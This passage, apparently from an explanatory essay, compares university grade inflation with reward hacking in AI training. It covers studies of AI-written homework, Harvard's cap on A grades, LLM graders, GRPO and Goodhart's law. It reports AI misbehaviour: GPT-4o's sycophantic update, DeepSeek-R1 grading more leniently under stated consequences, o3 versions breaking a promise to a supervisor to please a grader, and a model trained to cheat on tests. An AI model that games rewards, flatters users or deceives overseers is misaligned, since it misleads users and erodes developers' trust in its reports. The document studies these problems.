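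The share of A's rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. Across the university, the average course's share of A's rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Writing and coding made up only 24% of the tasks in an average course, so the estimate implies that AI raised its share of A's by about 3 points (0.24 × 13).

Chirikov's results are good evidence that AI did some of the students' work, and that the extra A's didn't come only from students learning more with its help. Chirikov separated courses by how much of the grade came from take-home work. If students had learned more, they should also have done better in courses that relied on supervised exams. Exposure to AI raised the share of A's by a statistically insignificant 1.7 points where homework counted for little, and the effect was 16 points larger where homework counted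 for more. Courses with more oral presentations, which AI could not easily do for students, showed no comparable rise. However, the corresponding homework result for average grades was not statistically significant.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan were more cautious. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, they used records of 138,386 students at a large public university in the Midwest. They measured exposure to AI by the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted teaching.

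Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect on grades depends on how long the pandemic's effects lasted. From 2020 to 2022, grades in courses with only unsupervised work fell by 0.06 points relative to courses with none. If that gap had closed by 2023, the right comparison is with the years before the pandemic, and AI raised grades by a statistically insignificant 0.010 points. If the gap persisted, the right comparison is with the pandemic years, and AI raised grades by a statistically significant 0.071 points. The researchers rule out an effect larger than 0.11 points. Grades at the university had been rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic, so even a 0.11-point effect would equal less than four years of the earlier trend.

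They also tested whether grades still sorted students in the same way. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, a college admissions test, earned grades about 0.21 points higher than others in the same course. This relationship weakened over time, but not detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work, which suggests that AI was not the reason. But the SAT measures what students could do before college, and a uniform rise in grades would not weaken its link with grades, just as it would not weaken the link between grades and pay.

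A third study, from a leading Israeli university, found larger gains among weaker students. Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, compared courses where at least 40% of the grade came from work that AI could help with, such as essays and take-home exams, with courses where at most 10% did. On a 100-point scale, grades in the first group rose 0.97 points more than in the other group in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and 1.48 points more in the second year. The probability of failing fell by about 30%. But when Hausman and colleagues matched similar courses, the first-year effect shrank and the second-year effect was no longer significant.

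They also argue that early experience with AI leaves students less prepared for later courses without it. The evidence is weak. Once they accounted for differences between courses and students, grades in the later courses were about half a point out of 100 lower, and the difference was not significant.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared the three studies by converting the results to a four-point grade scale and contrasting courses with high and low exposure.

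| Study | High exposure | Low exposure | Extra rise in average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | Any writing or coding tasks | None | 0.03 |
| Hausman and colleagues, first year | At least 40% of grade from AI-compatible work | At most 10% | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the conversion |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | More than about two thirds of grade from unsupervised work | About one third or less | −0.02 to 0.05, depending on the pandemic's effects |

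The studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Some of the remaining differences probably come from what each study measured. Chirikov looked for tasks that AI does well, whereas the other two looked mainly for work that students do unsupervised. The Midwestern data also leave out many business and computer science courses. The Israeli researchers let a course move between groups as its assessments changed, while the other two fixed each course's exposure in advance.

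The estimated rise in the share of A's is the result that depends most on whether the pandemic's effects lasted. The Midwestern estimate is 10.7 percentage points if those effects had faded, close to Chirikov's 13, but an insignificant 3 points if they persisted. The share of A's had also been rising in the more exposed courses since 2016, so even the larger estimate may partly reflect an older trend. AI has probably inflated grades somewhat where students write or code without supervision, but it has not yet had a large effect on average grades.

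### Caps and percentile ranks

Universities have had little success with milder remedies. Yale gave its faculty data about grades, and grades stayed high. Princeton and Wellesley went further and limited high grades, but the faculty at both later voted to lift the limits. Chirikov, summarising earlier research, notes that mandatory caps change students' choice of courses and their distribution across fields. A college that acts alone also risks harming its graduates if employers do not know about its stricter standard.

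In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A grades. From autumn 2027, instructors may give A's to 20% of the undergraduates in a course plus four more students, with no limit on A-minuses. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports the subcommittee's reasoning that instructors all saw the problem but none could fix it alone. A strict grader loses students to lenient colleagues, but a cap on everyone removes much of that penalty.

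Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of letter grades. The share will exceed 20% because each class can award four extra A's, which make a bigger difference in small classes. A lecture with 150 students can have 34 A's, or 23%, while a seminar with ten can have six, or 60%. In a class of five, everyone can get an A. Fifteen seminars of ten have as many students in total as the lecture but could award 90 A's, so the cap may give students who want an A a new reason to choose small courses.

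In a student association survey, 85% of respondents rejected the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Critics called it harsh and an intrusion on academic freedom. The classicist Richard Thomas objected that classes of 20 or fewer should be collaborative and that a cap would probably breed "cut-throat competition". Stephanie Burt, a professor of English who voted for the cap, agreed that it could discourage group work in some courses but thought that grades employers can understand were worth it. The subcommittee's members hope that once an A-minus is common, students will stop fearing it and take more intellectual risks.

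Harvard instructors who object to the policy can opt out by grading their courses only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against adding a "satisfactory-plus" grade for these courses. Harvard will review the policy after three years.

The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to award honours and prizes by average percentile rank instead of grade point average. The rank will not appear on transcripts. Unlike grades, percentile ranks cannot rise for everyone at once. Suppose a student scores one point for each classmate ranked below them and half a point for each classmate tied with them, and the percentile is the total divided by the number of classmates. Every pair of students then shares exactly one point, so the class average is always 50%, however the instructor grades. Giving everyone an A would put everyone at 50%, so an instructor cannot help a whole class towards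 honours by grading generously.

This protection also hides real improvement, because the average rank is still 50% even if every student in a course learns twice as much as last year's class. A student's rank also depends on who else enrols, so an ambitious student may avoid courses full of strong classmates, just as students now avoid strict graders.

A cap or a rank also can't show an instructor who did the work. If students write their essays with AI, a cap still limits the number of A's, but some may go to the students with the best software. Claybaugh separately recommends that instructors bring back seated exams, partly because of AI and partly because exams tend to produce a wider spread of grades.

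## Where does the comparison with reward hacking hold, and where does it fail?

Grade inflation and reward hacking both raise a score without the improvement that it should reflect. Their parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | Grade inflation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| True goal | Students learn | The system does what its developers intended |
| Proxy | Grades | Reward in training, or a test score |
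| Grader | Instructors, under their college's rules | A reward model, another language model, a simple program or a person |
| Who or what pushes the proxy up | Students, instructors, departments and colleges | A training process |
| What people use the score for | Mainly choosing among students | Changing how the system behaves |

The goals and proxies in grade inflation and reward hacking match well. Maths students and language models can both reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Is Not Enough* that rewarding only final answers can reinforce such reasoning. When they also rewarded sound reasoning that helped a second model solve the problem, one model family's score on maths problems rose from 64.7% to 69.2%. The two cases differ more in who grades and in what happens to the score afterwards.

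### Lenient graders and eager pleasers

Developers often use one language model to grade another when they have no answer key. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what models learn from such graders. In 814 training runs, they taught two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know", so guessing scored higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the grader was more likely than not to accept the guess.

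At its default setting, one grader accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. After training with this grader, one of the models gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. It had not learned to hold back an answer when unsure. The specific mistakes mostly did not spread to new questions. Graders accepted their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Similarly, a student whose history instructor accepts a wrong date may remember that date, but the more general lesson the student learns is that guessing is acceptable.

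Stricter grading caused a different problem. When Yue and Vance raised the grader's threshold until it accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the model answered "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. When the researchers blocked those words, the model gave the right capital in 94% of these cases. A grader that accepts fewer answers is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and neither is a college that awards fewer A's.

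Instructors may also grade more leniently when a low grade has serious consequences, as some reportedly did during the Vietnam draft. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI graders. They asked three language models to judge whether 1,520 answers were safe, either with neutral instructions or with one extra sentence about the consequences of the scores. In two versions of that sentence, low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown of the evaluated model. In another, high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

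Across 18,240 judgements, the largest change came from the grader DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful answers. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The threat of retraining lowered the figure by 7.1 points, and the threat of shutdown lowered it by 2.3. If the grader had been trying to protect the other model, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, and the prospect of release should, if anything, have made it stricter. The experiment is better evidence that irrelevant information can sway AI graders than that they grade other models leniently to protect them, as a kind instructor might do for a student.

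Gupta and colleagues also report that 58 of their 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change. Counting "no change" as support makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The comparisons also reuse the same answers, so they are not independent. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so a developer who read that reasoning would probably have missed the bias. But Harvard's instructors could describe the pressures on them when Claybaugh asked.

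User ratings of AI models are a counterpart to student ratings of instructors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

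The incentives in this episode look like those in teaching, though OpenAI does not make the comparison. A student can see her grade more easily than she can judge how much she learned, just as a user can tell whether an answer is pleasant more easily than whether it is right. The model corresponds to the instructor, not the student. The rating is the proxy, and an instructor can raise it with generous grades, as a model can with flattering answers. On this view, grade inflation is a kind of reward hacking, with good student ratings as the reward.

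Approval may not be the main cause in either case. Harvard found only a weak link between grades and student ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at successive stages of training in three openly documented models. Most of it was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The study did not test thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account. But it suggests that removing user approval from training would leave much of the flattery in place.

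### Moving the scale or exploiting it

In grade inflation, the grader usually has something to gain. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, build this into a model with three parties: a subject who wants to pass a test, an evaluator who designs it, and a society that wants it to identify some quality. They describe the subject by a *state*, which covers everything relevant, such as what a student knows and how she learned it. Four sets of states matter:

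- *P*, the states that pass the test
- *R*, the states that the subject can reach with the effort available
- *I*ₑ, the states that the evaluator wants to approve
- *I*ₛ, the states that society wants the evaluator to approve

A good test passes a student exactly when her state is in *I*ₛ. Laufer and colleagues describe grade inflation as an enlargement of *I*ₑ relative to *I*ₛ, because the college becomes willing to treat more states as deserving a high grade. This harms people who rely on the grade, but students, instructors and the college can all gain from it, so they have little reason to object.

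In typical reward hacking, the scoring rule stays the same and the system's behavior changes. The formula for scoring DeepMind's block-stacking robot never changed, but the robot learned to satisfy it by turning the block upside down, which was not what the designers intended. In grade inflation, the standard for a high grade can loosen, so a student can get a higher grade without doing better work.

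Laufer and colleagues draw a similar contrast in athletics. Runners may go faster because someone has made them springier shoes, or because the organisers have laid a springier track, as they did for the Tokyo Olympics. Reward hacking is usually like the shoes, and grade inflation is usually like the track, so the remedies differ. Developers who notice the upside-down block can rewrite the formula, but a college that wants stricter grading has to persuade instructors to give up something that benefits them.

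AI-written homework resembles reward hacking more closely than the older causes of grade inflation do, because the work changes while the instructor's standard stays the same. Chirikov observes that the older causes operate only after a student has handed in the work.

An AI system might also learn to weaken its grader. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that, under their assumptions, a system puts too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system would also degrade the evaluation, much as a student might pester a professor into raising grades. But the pressure would still come from the system being evaluated, whereas a college has its own reasons to grade generously.

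### When everyone's score goes up

Grades can affect how much students study, but colleges and employers use them mainly to sort people. In AI training, the whole purpose of a score is to change the model's behaviour. A rise in scores can therefore have different effects from a rise in grades, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method.

In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The method then converts each reward *R* into an *advantage*, using a formula set out in *SCOPE-RL* (2026):

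advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a model writes one poor, one fair and one good answer.

| What the grader does | Scores (poor, fair, good) | Advantages (poor, fair, good) |
|---|---|---|
| Grades accurately | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Adds 0.2 to every score | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
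| Adds 0.5 to every score, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Adds 0.8 to every score, up to a maximum of 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Adds 0.7 to the poor answer only | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.98, −1.37, 0.39 |

If every score rises by the same amount, the group mean rises by that amount too, so the advantages don't change. If there is a maximum score, inflation first raises the fair answer to the same score as the good one, and training then encourages both equally. Once all three answers have the maximum score, the formula would divide by zero, so standard implementations set the advantages to zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

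Uneven leniency does the most harm here, because training then favours a poor answer that the grader might prefer for being long or flattering. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The familiar picture of grade inflation, in which everyone's grades rise together, is therefore a poor guide to reward hacking under this method.

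Ceilings are common in practice. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, a group gives no signal when its answers are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of this as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly and *G* is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the probability is less than 1% if the model is right half the time, 43% if it is right 90% of the time, and 92% if it is right 99% of the time.

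This kind of ceiling can reflect real mastery, as when a whole class earns its A's. But the model still needs something to learn from, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the range of useful questions shrinks as the model improves. It recommends rewards with more than two levels, or a method that skips groups in which all the answers agree.

Artificially widening the range of scores does not help. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this by adding made-up answers with zero reward to groups in which every real answer was correct. This gave the real answers positive advantages again, but the advantages were all equal, and every version of the technique performed worse than ordinary GRPO. A college would gain just as little by putting a class of straight A's on a longer scale without asking instructors to make finer judgements.

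### Decades of grading and days of training

Grades rose over decades through the choices of many people who often wanted different things, whereas training usually pushes one system towards one overall score in fast, repeated updates. For example, each of Yue and Vance's runs took only 120 steps.

Reinforcement learning can apply far more pressure than any college does when it chooses among its students' essays. According to an older OpenAI post about models of the GPT-3 generation, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising text could typically go a certain distance before the true objective began to fall. To apply as much pressure by simple selection as training had by that point, someone would have to generate about 60,000 answers and keep the one that the reward model scored highest.

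More optimisation pressure does not always do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) introduce the law with students who cheat in exams, then test it in small simulated worlds. They optimised proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This shows that the decline is neither rare nor inevitable, but the percentage depends on the worlds and proxies they sampled, so it is not an estimate for language models.

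Employers who distrust grades can also interview applicants or test them, and Chirikov expects employers to need more such screening as AI makes grades less informative. A training process has only the scores that developers give it. The developers can consult other evidence, but they might not act on it. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

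### When harder selection backfires

Strong pressure can merely stop helping or can do harm, depending partly on how often the grader makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this with the formula behind regressional Goodhart, in which the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. They examine what happens to *G* when someone keeps only the options with the highest *M* and the selection gets stricter.

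Stricter selection still helps in the earlier exam example, where knowledge and luck followed bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. Students in the top 1% of marks are on average 24 points above the mean in knowledge, and those in the top 0.1% are on average 30 points above it.

Now suppose that a software fault also adds 100 points to one mark in a thousand, regardless of what the student knows. The top 1% are still about 22 points above the mean in knowledge. But the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of students who benefited from the fault, and on average they know no more than anyone else. An admissions officer who admitted only the top 0.1% would therefore get students who know less, on average, than if they had admitted the top 1%.

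The difference lies in the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with bell-shaped errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavy tail and the goal has a fixed maximum, the correlation can turn negative. The average value of the goal then rises at first but eventually falls back to what random choice would achieve. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

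This may not happen if the goal itself has a heavy tail. If exceptionally good options are common enough compared with exceptionally large errors, the measure remains an excellent guide. But if the worst options also tend to have the largest errors, selecting strictly on the measure can make the outcome worse without limit.

We cannot tell from grade data which of these cases applies to AI. A grade has a maximum, so no error can exceed the distance from an F to an A. Inflated grades tend to produce ties at the top, whereas a reward model with no maximum score could give one bad answer an enormous score. The shape of the tail also depends on the grader and what is being graded, so we could infer little about a reward model's errors even from perfect data on instructors' errors. Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal. They acknowledge that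 this is probably false for algorithms in use, and it may be false in schools too, since the students who know least may gain the most from cheating.

### Does a trained system pursue reward?

A student who wants an A may study what her instructor likes. Comparing a model to this student suggests that the model wants a high reward, but the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained model need not have any goal that involves reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, in which a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

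Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If developers rewarded it for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Most reward hacking does not require such a system. ChatGPT could mention goblins because training had made those words more likely, just as a student may keep padding her essays long after teachers have stopped grading them for length.

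*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models respond to what they believe a grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

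A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

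These results make it harder to dismiss the comparison with a grade-seeking student, but they do not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever its motive. A model might follow the grader because it treats the grader's preferences as the best guide to what the task requires. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models know about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce one spontaneously.
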